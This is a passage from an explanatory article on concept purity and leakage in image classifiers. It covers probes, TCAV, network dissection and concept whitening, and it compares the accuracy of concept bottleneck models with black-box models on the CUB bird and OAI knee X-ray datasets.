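# Concept Purity in Neural Classifiers and the Accuracy Cost of Concept Bottleneck Models

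## Concepts, black-box classifiers and what purity means

Concept purity is a property of a classifier's internal values. A value that represents a human concept, such as "striped", is pure when it carries the information in that concept and reveals no more about other concepts than the true label for "striped" would. Purity is a topic in interpretability, the study of how machine learning models reach their outputs, and most of the work on it concerns images. It matters because people often explain a classifier's decision by naming the concepts behind it. Such an explanation is misleading if the value labelled "striped" also varies with colour or with the species of the animal.

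One response is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), a classifier that first predicts a list of named concepts and then predicts the label from those predictions alone. A CBM needs concept labels for its training images and may lose some accuracy. Its named concepts can also be impure.

In this literature, a concept is a property that people can name and recognise in an input. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty methods, counts scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours as concepts, provided that someone can label images with them. "Bone spur" is a concept for knee X-rays and "black wing" is one for birds.

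### From pixels to a label

An image enters a neural network as a grid of numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear function to the results and passes them on. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) describes the network as a sequence of functions, each of which maps the image to an intermediate representation. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a unit is one element of a hidden layer. In the convolutional networks common in image work, the unit of interest is usually a filter, which detects the same small pattern at every position and produces a map of responses. The last layer turns the final hidden values into one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction.

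Training adjusts a black-box classifier's weights only to predict the correct labels, so no layer has to match any named concept. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that training directly pushes the last hidden values to be linearly separable by label. Any such separation in earlier layers is a by-product. Training has even less direct influence on how the network represents a concept like "striped", which does not appear in the training objective.

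Suppose a hidden layer has 512 units. Its values for one image form a list h of 512 numbers, or a point in a 512-dimensional "latent space". A direction in that space is a list of weights w, and an image's score along the direction is the weighted sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂h₅₁₂. A single unit corresponds to the direction where its own weight is 1 and the others are 0. A concept vector is a direction that a researcher picks to stand for a concept, usually by training a linear classifier to separate images that show the concept from images that do not.

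A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal values as input and tests what information they contain. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places without changing the network. They trained linear probes at 16 successive points of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to predict the image's label. The probes' error fell from 94% near the input to 31% at the last point. Later layers cannot contain more information about the label than earlier ones, so the error fell because the information was in a form that a linear classifier could use better. A probe's result therefore depends on the kind of probe as well as on the layer.

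A successful probe also does not show that the network uses what the probe found. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about X-rays. Even if some combination of units predicts "narrow joint space" well, it is hard to test whether that combination affects the diagnosis.

### Spreading and mixing

A concept can be spread over many units, so that no single unit fully represents it. A unit or direction can also be mixed, meaning it represents more than one concept.

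Fong and Vedaldi worked with 1,189 labelled concepts, more than 18 for every filter in the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. They argued that a network representing so many concepts with so few filters would have to combine filters and reuse them across concepts. They found that most concepts did need several filters and that filters often served several concepts. For example, one filter in a late layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

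A concept vector combines many units, so it can represent a concept that is spread across them. It does not by itself prevent mixing, because a direction that accurately separates striped from unstriped images may also separate red images from the rest. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, attribute this problem to ordinary training, which does not force different concepts into different directions. Their "concept whitening" layer adds a constraint that does.

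### AUC and a worked example

The usual yardstick for mixing is AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a score ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(score with > score without) + ½ · P(score with = score without)

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC needs no cut-off between "present" and "absent", and a concept's rarity does not inflate it. If one image in ten shows a concept, a classifier that always answers "absent" is right 90% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5.

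Suppose two concepts, "striped" and "red", are independent and each present in half of all images. A "striped" score with an AUC of 0.98 for stripes and 0.50 for red is pure by this measure. A "striped" score with an AUC of 0.98 for stripes but 0.75 for red is impure, because someone who saw only that score could guess the colour better than chance, even though the true label for stripes contains no information about colour.

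A single score can have an AUC of 0.98 for stripes and 0.75 for red. Suppose there are equal numbers of four kinds of image, and the score ranks red striped images highest, then images that are only striped, then images that are only red, then images that are neither. Every striped image outranks every unstriped one, so the AUC for stripes is 1.00. A random red image and a random non-red image can form four equally likely pairings. The red image ranks higher in all of them except only red against only striped, so the AUC for red is 3/4, or 0.75. Now suppose 8% of the only-red images land just above the only-striped group, and another 8% land below the images that are neither. The AUC for stripes falls to (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.92)/4 = 0.98, and the AUC for red stays at (1 + 1 + 0.92 + 0.08)/4 = 0.75.

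In the version without errors, the extra information about red lies entirely in how the scores order images within the striped group and within the unstriped group, so rounding each score to "present" or "absent" would remove it. The literature therefore distinguishes soft concepts, which a model passes on as continuous scores, from hard concepts, which it rounds first. Leakage is any information about the task or other concepts that a learned concept score contains but the true concept label does not.

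Ranking images by their raw scores can also understate leakage. If the red images had the highest and lowest scores and the others fell in the middle, the AUC for red could be 0.50 even though the colour could be predicted from the score. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, therefore train a small non-linear probe to predict the other concept from the score, and compute the AUC from the probe's output. With the error-free score above, the probe could learn which bands hold the red images and reach 1.00 instead of 0.75.

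### When concepts go together in the world

The baseline of 0.50 works in this example only because stripes and red are independent. Many real concepts are not independent, such as "airplane" and "sky", which Chen and colleagues mention. Suppose that 40% of images with sky contain an airplane, and that no image without sky does. If we use the true airplane label, 1 or 0, as a score for sky, a random image with sky scores higher than a random image without it 40% of the time and ties 60% of the time. The AUC is therefore 0.40 + 0.60/2 = 0.70. A perfect airplane detector that outputs only "present" or "absent" would also get 0.70, so it would be a mistake to call it impure for scoring above 0.50.

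Forcing the figure down to 0.50 would make matters worse, because the score would then contain information about the sky that the airplane label does not. A score that ranked every airplane image above all others could reach 0.50 for sky only by ranking images with sky but no airplane below images without sky five times out of six.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore call a learned representation of a concept pure if it predicts the other concepts about as well as the concept's own true labels do. This comparison matters in practice because they found strong correlations among the concept labels in CUB, the bird dataset used in most bottleneck research. Scores based on the comparison remain in use, for instance in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), alongside later definitions that use mutual information.

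Purity in this sense compares scores with labels and does not account for where in the image the evidence came from. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports models that had no impurity by such measures, even though their concept predictions depended on parts of the input unrelated to the concept.

### Explaining a finished network or building the concepts in

Post-hoc analysis is one of two main strategies for obtaining concepts from a classifier. It uses probes or concept vectors to look for concepts in the hidden layers of a trained black box. This doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy, but it can only find concepts that the classifier happened to learn in training.

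The alternative is to put the concepts into the model, and the CBM is its standard form. Koh and colleagues write its prediction as

y = f(g(x))

where x is the input, g is the concept encoder, which maps the input to k concept scores, and f is the label predictor, which maps those scores to the label y. Their recipe starts from an ordinary network. They resize one layer to have exactly k units and add a training penalty that pushes each unit towards its assigned concept. The two parts can learn separately or together, a choice that affects both accuracy and leakage. Users need concept labels only for training, since the finished model predicts the concepts itself.

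The idea behind concept bottleneck models is older than the name. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as hair colour, age group and eyeglasses. A final classifier compared the trait scores of two photographs and decided whether they showed the same person. To train the trait classifiers, they collected more than 125,000 confirmed labels from online workers in a month for less than $5,000. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test, the trait classifiers alone reached 83.62% accuracy. Adding "simile" classifiers, which score how much a part of a face resembles that of a reference person, raised accuracy to 85.29%, the best result at the time.

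In the same year, *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used an attribute layer for a different purpose, to recognise animals for which the system had a description but no training images. The dataset paired over 30,000 images of 50 animal classes with 85 attributes.

End-to-end networks, which learn to predict the answer directly from pixels, soon did better. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) reported 99.63% accuracy on the same face test, slightly above the 99.20% that Kumar and colleagues had measured for people. These results are weak evidence that concepts reduce accuracy, though they left that impression. The 2009 system also used hand-designed image features and much simpler classifiers, so the 14-point gap reflects those differences as well as the attribute layer.

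### Accuracy, interventions and missing concepts

Task accuracy is how often the final label is right, and concept accuracy is how often the predicted concepts are right. Neither measures purity. The error-free "striped" score above has perfect concept accuracy and still reveals the colour. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that accurate concepts in trained models can also leak, and that leakage is hard to notice because it need not hurt performance.

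An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with another, usually the true one, and recomputes the label. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur in an image of a knee is an artefact can set "bone spur" to absent and get a new grade. This changes the model's value, not the knee itself, so a concept can be useful for interventions without causing the disease. Interventions require the label to depend on the concept scores. If a network predicts the concepts and the label separately from the same hidden layer, editing a concept does not change the label. Impurity can also make an intervention remove useful information. If a "striped" score also carries information about colour, overwriting the score to correct a mistake removes that information too.

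A concept set is incomplete when it leaves out something that the label depends on. If two bird species agree on every listed attribute, no label predictor can use the true concept values to tell them apart. A designer can add a side channel, a route from the input to the label predictor that bypasses the named concepts. Koh and colleagues note that the side channel may also carry information about a named concept, so a user can no longer change that concept's influence cleanly. Even without a side channel, training can favour concept scores that leak information the list omits.

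### Two datasets and one question

Two datasets recur throughout the research:

- **CUB** (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with crowd workers' labels for 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Most CBM studies use a version by Koh and colleagues with 112 attributes and class-level labels, which means that every image of a species gets the same concept values by majority vote.
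- **OAI** (Osteoarthritis Initiative), as Koh and colleagues prepared it, has 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients, and the task is to predict the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale. Its 10 graded clinical concepts, among them bone spurs and joint space narrowing, have instance-level labels, which radiologists recorded separately for each image.

CBMs often come close to black-box accuracy on these tasks and sometimes match it. To check whether that accuracy comes from the concepts, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers to name the species from the true instance-level attributes alone. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, whereas the reported accuracy for widely used concept-based models is more than 70%.

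The gap does not prove that those models misuse their concepts. The CUB labels are noisy, and a photograph can show degrees of a property that a yes-or-no label does not record, so Saralajew and colleagues treat the figure as a reference point, not a ceiling. But the extra accuracy may also come from information that the named concepts do not express, which reaches the label predictor through leakage or a side channel. Or the concept encoder may predict "curved beak" from the general look of the species, making little use of the beak itself. A person who then inspects the beak and corrects the score is changing a number that the label predictor has learned to use as evidence of species.

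## Measurements inside trained classifiers, and concept whitening

The simplest place to look for a concept in a black-box classifier is a single unit. If one filter responded only to lamps, its output could serve as a "lamp" score with no further training. A concept spread over many units requires a concept vector instead. Researchers have tried both approaches on networks trained without concept labels, and the problems they encountered led to concept whitening, which changes the network itself.

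### Matching single units to concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed an automatic way to match filters to concepts. They assembled Broden, a set of images labelled with 1,197 concepts that range from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of its labels outline the concept pixel by pixel. For each filter, the method takes four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the filter's map of responses.
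2. Set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of the filter's responses exceed, across all images and positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. For each concept, take the area where the marked region and the concept's outline overlap, and divide it by the area that at least one of them covers, with both areas summed over the images. This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU).

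A filter counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of concepts with at least one detector.

The threshold of 0.04 is low. If the marked region and the outline have the same area, they need to overlap by only 8%. Some leniency is unavoidable because the method marks only about 0.5% of positions, so even a filter that responded only inside a concept covering 10% of the pixels would score about 0.05. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

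They also had human raters check the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In its last convolutional layer, raters accepted a human-written description for 194 of the 256 filters. For those filters, raters found 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, against 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37% for automatic labels and 82% for human-written ones. The kinds of concept that filters respond to also change with depth. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that 36 of the 57 interpretable filters in the first layer responded to colours and 2 to objects. In the last convolutional layer, 12 of the 194 responded to colours and 114 to objects.

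Earlier work had suggested that random combinations of units are as interpretable as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They replaced each filter's output with a random mixture of all 256, chosen so that the next layer could undo the mixing exactly. The rotated layer therefore holds the same information and supports the same accuracy, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training aligns some concepts with single units, even though its objective does not require this.

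The same experiment shows that accuracy is a poor guide to how well units match concepts. Adding batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's values during training, also left accuracy on scenes about the same (50.5% against 50.0%) but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it trains.

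A detector is not necessarily pure. The method keeps only the best-matching label, so it would give a single name to a GoogLeNet filter that responds to both horses and dogs. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any unit, and that a match does not show what the unit contributes to the prediction. Researchers would have to remove the unit and see what changes to measure that contribution.

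A shortage of units explains only some of the missing concepts. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 filters, many more detectors appeared, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new concepts.

### Finding a direction for a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method of looking for concepts in combinations of units. An analyst collects images that show a concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. Thirty concept images were enough in some of the experiments. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's hidden values for the two sets. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept images.

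The second half of the method tests whether moving in that direction affects a class. Let a be the layer's values for an image x, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns those values into a score for "zebra". The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

which is positive if a small step from a in the direction v raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. If 80 out of 100 zebra images have a positive value, the score is 0.8, whether the effects are large or tiny.

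Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with many sets of random images, typically 500, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this test removed a spuriously high score for "dotted" in zebras.

They also tested TCAV against a known answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture, and varied how often the word matched the class. They used accuracy on pictures without words to measure how much each network relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores followed the same pattern. For cabs, the picture mattered more than the word in all four networks. For cucumbers, the picture's score rose as the words became less reliable. Fifty people who instead saw saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect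 the output, correctly identified whether the picture or the word mattered more 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is good evidence that TCAV can detect what a network relies on when the alternatives are easy to tell apart. Captions and photographs are very different, and Kim and colleagues could build separate examples of each. Concepts that usually appear together are harder to separate. When the team sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because CEOs wear suits.

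Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, use many concept vectors at once to explain a prediction. In the networks they study, the last layer has a list of weights w for each class, and the class score is the weighted sum of the hidden values. They approximate those weights as a sum of concept vectors:

w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

Each q is a concept vector, each s is a positive coefficient, and r is the part the concepts don't explain. The method adds one concept at a time, each time choosing the one that makes r smallest. Multiplying each term by an image's hidden values gives that concept's contribution to the score.

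For one picture that a network classified as a living room, "wall" contributed 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%, while 40.2% remained unexplained. For a topiary garden, "hedge" contributed 21%, but "tail" and "sheep" also appeared among the top concepts, and 46% remained unexplained. The vocabulary consisted of 660 objects and parts, so it had no separate terms for evidence from colour or texture. The percentages for individual concepts are also less reliable when two vectors point in nearly the same direction, because the method can then shift credit from one to the other with little effect on the fit.

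### What linear probes can miss

Both methods assume that a linear classifier can find the concept. Koh and colleagues tested this with concepts that birdwatchers and radiologists use. They trained linear probes on a standard black-box model and compared them with concept bottleneck models.

| Measure | Probe on a black box | Concept bottleneck models |
|---|---|---|
| CUB: share of concept values that are wrong | 0.093 | 0.031 to 0.034 |
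| CUB: F1 score (1 is perfect) | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| OAI: typical error, in standard deviations | 0.68 | 0.53 to 0.54 |
| OAI: correlation with the true grade | 0.72 | 0.84 |

The F1 score balances missed attributes against false alarms. It does not count correct "absent" answers, which are easy when most attributes are absent. Koh and colleagues probed several layers for the X-rays and reported the best result, but they probed only one layer for the birds.

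The results show that training for concepts gives more accurate concept predictions than applying a linear probe to the black box, but they do not show that the black box lacked the information. On CUB, every bird of a species has the same concept values, and the black box predicted the correct species for 82.5% of the test images. Looking up the predicted species in a table of attributes would therefore give all 112 concepts correctly for those images. For this lookup to match the probe's error of 0.093, the species predicted for the remaining 17.5% would have to differ from the true species on more than half the attributes on average (0.093/0.175 = 0.53). That is unlikely for birds similar enough to confuse. The network's output therefore contained more information about the concept labels than the linear probe recovered.

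A probe's accuracy also depends on the images used to train it. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) studied a melanoma classifier with an AUC of 0.91. With random images as the examples without the concept, probes for clinical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised this to between 60% and 75%. Probes for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which are features of the photograph and not of the disease, reached 80% to 90%. An analyst who kept only the most accurate probes would therefore be left mostly with probes for artefacts.

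One response is to drop the assumption that a concept lies on one side of a flat boundary. Concept activation regions, which Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed in 2022, use a non-linear classifier to mark out the parts of the hidden space where examples of the concept are common. The examples can then form several clusters, as striped animals and striped shirts might. But a more flexible classifier can work out a concept from other information in the layer, so its success is weaker evidence that the network represents the concept in a simple form.

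A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's values from a much longer list of features, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any given image. Each active feature adds its own direction to the reconstruction. Training uses no predefined list of concepts and no concept labels, so someone has to name the features afterwards, usually by looking at the images that activate them most. A name can fit those images well even if the feature also responds weakly to other things. The directions must also overlap to some extent, because a layer with 512 units has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, and the list of features is usually longer than that. Some of the bottlenecks discussed later use features found this way as their concepts.

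All of these methods can make the opposite error of finding a concept that the network does not use. Nicolson and colleagues could detect stripes with more than 96% accuracy in every layer they tested of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. TCAV scores from a late layer suggested that stripes made "tiger" or "leopard" more likely, but scores from earlier layers suggested that these classes were not sensitive to stripes.

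Such disagreements between layers are fairly common, and an analyst who looks at only one layer would not notice them. Nicolson and colleagues measured how much layers agree on whether a concept raises or lowers a class score, on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (full agreement). The average was 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts, but in 14% of cases at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

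### Vectors that carry several concepts

A concept vector can detect its concept accurately and still be impure. To study this, Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes in which they could control which properties appear together. They compared concept vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

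When colours and shapes were independent, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were not positively similar. When only triangles could be red, they were slightly similar. When red and triangles always appeared together, the two vectors were almost as similar to each other as repeated versions of the same vector. The last result is expected, since no method could use such images to tell the two concepts apart.

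The class "striped triangles" depends only on texture and shape. In the dataset with independent properties, only "stripes" and "triangle" got high TCAV scores across several layers. In the middle case, where only triangles could be red, "red" got high scores too. Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the network was using colour, because it made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. They conclude that the overlap between the vectors caused the high score.

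Their conclusion is plausible, but perfect accuracy does not prove it. Every red shape in that dataset is a triangle, so a network could use red as extra evidence for a triangle without making an error. Testing the network on red squares, which it never saw in training, would better distinguish the two explanations.

The vector for "red" also had negative cosine similarity with the vectors for "blue" and "green", because each shape has only one colour. This need not be an impurity, since the true label "red" also rules out the other colours. Cosine similarity alone cannot show whether the score carries more information than the label.

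One remedy is to force the vectors apart after training. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, worked with CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces labelled with 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often appear together in its images, so their vectors point in similar directions. Erogullari and colleagues train all the vectors together and minimise

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

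The first term measures how well each vector fits its own concept. In the second term, C is a table with one vector per row, so CCᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of vectors. This term is smallest when each vector has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

In the VGG16 network, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 made the vectors almost perfectly orthogonal, and the average AUC was slightly higher than without the penalty. With much larger values, the AUC dropped sharply because the vectors no longer matched their concepts. The effect also varied by concept. In a separate run, the AUC rose for "pale skin", fell for "young" and hardly changed for "black hair".

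The new vectors were better for editing. In a model that generates faces, moving along the original "necktie" vector added a necktie but also a moustache and glasses. The orthogonal vector added the necktie with much less change to the rest of the face. In another experiment, Erogullari and colleagues stamped a date on 40% of the images of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier would learn to use the stamp as a shortcut. They often also added a white box to the stamped images. Removing the original "timestamp" direction from the network's hidden values improved accuracy a little on stamped images but reduced it considerably on clean ones. Removing the orthogonal direction gave good accuracy on both.

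These results show that orthogonal vectors cause less collateral damage when someone edits the network. They do not show that the scores are pure, for two reasons. First, beards and neckties really do go together in CelebA, so a pure "beard" score should predict neckties as well as the true beard label does. Second, two directions at right angles can still give correlated scores. For directions u and v, the covariance of the two scores is

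cov(u·h, v·h) = uᵀΣv

where h is the layer's list of values and Σ is the table of variances and covariances of its units. If u and v are at right angles, this is guaranteed to be zero only when the units are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Single units are the simplest example, because their directions are always at right angles to each other but their values can be highly correlated.

### The geometry behind concept whitening

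Chen and colleagues had used a similar argument to explain why directions in an ordinary network can mislead. Their first point concerns the origin of the space. Suppose a layer has two units, and the images of two concepts have average values of (10, 1) and (10, −1). The cosine similarity of these averages is

(10·10 + 1·(−1)) / (√101 · √101) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

so the two concepts look almost identical. If the two groups are equally large and make up all the data, the overall average is (10, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. The groups are as far apart as before, and only the origin has moved.

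Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is easy to fix, for example by adding a bias term. With a bias term, a linear classifier would find the vertical direction in this example even without centring. The problem mainly affects methods that measure a direction from the origin to a group of images.

Centring each unit and scaling it to a standard deviation of 1 does not remove the correlations between units. Suppose two units have a correlation of 0.9. The images form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal, with a variance of 1.9 along it and 0.1 across it. If two concepts have averages of (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2), their cosine similarity is 0.92, but the difference between them lies entirely across the cloud, where images vary little. The averages become (1.03, 0.89) and (1.03, −0.89) when measured in standard deviations along and across the cloud, and their cosine similarity drops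 to 0.14.

This change of scale is called whitening. A concept whitening layer applies it inside the network and then turns the axes towards chosen concepts:

1. **Centre.** Subtract each unit's average value.
2. **Whiten.** Multiply the values by a matrix W for which WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. Every unit then has a variance of 1 and no correlation with any other unit.
3. **Rotate.** Multiply by an orthogonal matrix, which turns the space without stretching it. The values remain uncorrelated however the space is turned, so the layer is free to choose the rotation that gives the examples of each concept the highest average value on that concept's own axis.
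4. **Alternate.** Train the rest of the network on its ordinary task while the rotation stays fixed. After every 20 batches of images, show the network examples of the concepts and update only the rotation.

The freedom in step 3 is the same one Bau and colleagues used to destroy the match between units and concepts. Whitening alone leaves the axes pointing in arbitrary directions, so the concept examples are needed to set their directions.

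These examples can come from a separate dataset. Chen and colleagues trained on Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, without using concept labels for it. For concept examples, they used objects cropped from MS COCO, a collection of photographs with boxes drawn around 80 types of object. A concept whitening layer can replace a batch normalisation layer in an already trained network, which then needs only one more pass through the training data. This takes much less work than labelling every training image with every concept, as an ordinary concept bottleneck model requires.

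### How pure the whitened axes are

Chen and colleagues compared whitening with ordinary training by measuring the cosine similarity between image representations in the 16th layer of ResNet18. They divided the average similarity between images of different concepts by the average similarity between images of the same concept. A ratio of 1 means that images of different concepts are, on average, as similar as images of the same concept.

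| Network | Ratio | Average similarity between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| With an extra loss for classifying the concepts | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| With concept whitening | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The second row matters for concept bottleneck models because they use a similar loss. Training some units to identify the concepts barely separated the concepts in the layer as a whole, so a network can classify concepts well without separating them there.

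The low figures for whitening are less surprising, since a layer that removes correlations will tend to reduce cosine similarity. The high figures for the other two networks may also partly reflect the choice of images. The networks were trained on whole scenes, but the concept images were cut-out objects, which may resemble each other simply because they are not scenes.

AUC gives a more independent test. Chen and colleagues chose 14 of the 80 concepts at random and measured how well each concept's axis ranked images of that concept above images of the other 79. They compared these axes with TCAV vectors, interpretable basis decomposition vectors and the best single filter in a standard network. The whitened axes generally had the highest AUC across the eight layers tested. In the 16th layer, their AUC was 0.993 for "airplane", 0.966 for "person" and 0.906 for "bed".

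The comparison somewhat favours whitening. Chen and colleagues trained the competing vectors to separate each concept from random images in the main dataset, which were whole scenes, and then tested the vectors against other cut-out objects. A vector that had partly learned to tell objects from scenes would do badly on this test, even if the network represented the concept well. Training those vectors against the other 79 concepts would make the comparison fairer.

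This AUC also differs from purity as defined earlier. It catches strong mixing, since an "airplane" axis that gave high values to birds would lose some AUC. But an axis with a perfect AUC could still carry information about other concepts, like the error-free "striped" score. Later experiments found such leakage in whitened concepts.

Whitening can work against purity, because it removes correlations found in the true labels, such as the one between "airplane" and "sky". Chen and colleagues recognise that this may be too strict. They suggest giving each group of related concepts several axes that are allowed to correlate with each other, and removing correlations only between groups.

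An axis also doesn't always represent the concept it is named after. In the second layer, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis mostly had a white or grey object on a blue background. The "bed" axis responded to warm colours. Early layers cannot recognise whole objects, so the rotation aligns each axis with whatever simple property best matches the examples. AUCs in that layer were therefore lower, at 0.818 for "airplane" and 0.692 for "bed".

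Giving each concept a separate axis makes it easier to test whether the network uses that concept. Chen and colleagues shuffled the values on one axis between images and measured how much the network's loss increased. Shuffling "airplane" had a large effect on recognising airfields and almost none on recognising bedrooms. In a study of skin lesions, the axis for patients under 20 had almost no effect on predictions of malignancy, while the axis for lesions of at least 10 mm had a larger effect than most. Unlike a probe's accuracy, these figures measure the effect on the output, but they include the effect of any other information on the same axis as well as that of the concept.

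### Accuracy with a whitening layer

On Places365, replacing one batch normalisation layer with concept whitening changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The accuracies are averages over five runs, each with three randomly chosen concepts, and over different positions for the layer.

| Network | Original accuracy | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
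| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

Increasing the number of concepts from three to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On the skin lesions, average accuracy over the two classes rose from 71.65% to 72.26%. The whitened networks on Places365 had one more pass of training than the originals, which may have raised their accuracy a little.

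Whitening reduces accuracy so little largely because it does not restrict what the network can use. The 16th layer of ResNet18 has 512 axes. Even when nine of them represent named concepts, the later layers can still use the other 503. In a concept bottleneck model, the label predictor receives only the named concepts.

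## Accuracy comparisons between concept bottlenecks and black boxes

Restricting the label predictor to named concepts can lower accuracy because the concept set may be incomplete, or because the concept encoder may make mistakes that the label predictor cannot correct. The most direct way to measure this loss is to train a concept bottleneck model and a black box on the same images and compare their errors, as Koh and colleagues did for the birds in CUB and the knee X-rays in OAI.

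### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Write xᵢ for the i-th image, yᵢ for its label and cᵢⱼ for the true value of its j-th concept. As before, g is the concept encoder and f is the label predictor. The losses L_C and L_Y measure the error in a concept and in the label. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

- **Independent.** The encoder minimises Σᵢⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ). Separately, the label predictor minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ). It sees only true concept values in training but has to work with predicted ones afterwards.
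- **Sequential.** The encoder learns in the same way and then stays fixed. The label predictor minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ), so it can learn to allow for the encoder's usual mistakes.
- **Joint.** Both parts learn together and minimise Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)]. The label loss now also affects the encoder, so the concept scores can shift in whatever way helps to predict the label.

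The weight λ sets how heavily the joint scheme penalises concept errors relative to label errors. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary black box with a layer of k units. As λ grows, the label loss has less influence on the encoder, and the result approaches the sequential scheme. Koh and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one with the best label accuracy among models that still predicted the concepts well, which gave λ = 1 for the X-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds. These values are not directly comparable, because the two tasks use different loss functions and the formula adds up one loss per concept, so the total weight on the 112 bird attributes is about 1.1.

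The table gives the results on held-out images. The OAI results are root mean square errors, which measure the typical size of an error on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | CUB: share of species wrong | OAI: error in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.240 | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.243 | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.199 | 0.418 |
| Standard black box, with a layer of k units | 0.175 | 0.441 |
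| Black box without that layer | 0.173 | 0.443 |
| Black box with an extra loss for predicting concepts | 0.162 | 0.425 |

On CUB, the concept bottleneck models were between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points less accurate than the standard model. On OAI, none was less accurate, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better.

Removing the narrow layer from the black box (second-to-last row) hardly changed its error, so the bottlenecks' lower accuracy on CUB comes from tying that layer to the concepts, not from its size. The black box in the last row learned from the same concept labels as the bottlenecks but did not have to pass its prediction through the concepts. It is arguably a fairer comparison than the standard model, which had less information to learn from. Against it, the joint bottleneck's accuracy deficit on CUB grows to 3.7 points, and its advantage on OAI shrinks to 0.007,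 which is within the variation between training runs.

### Why the birds cost accuracy and the X-rays did not

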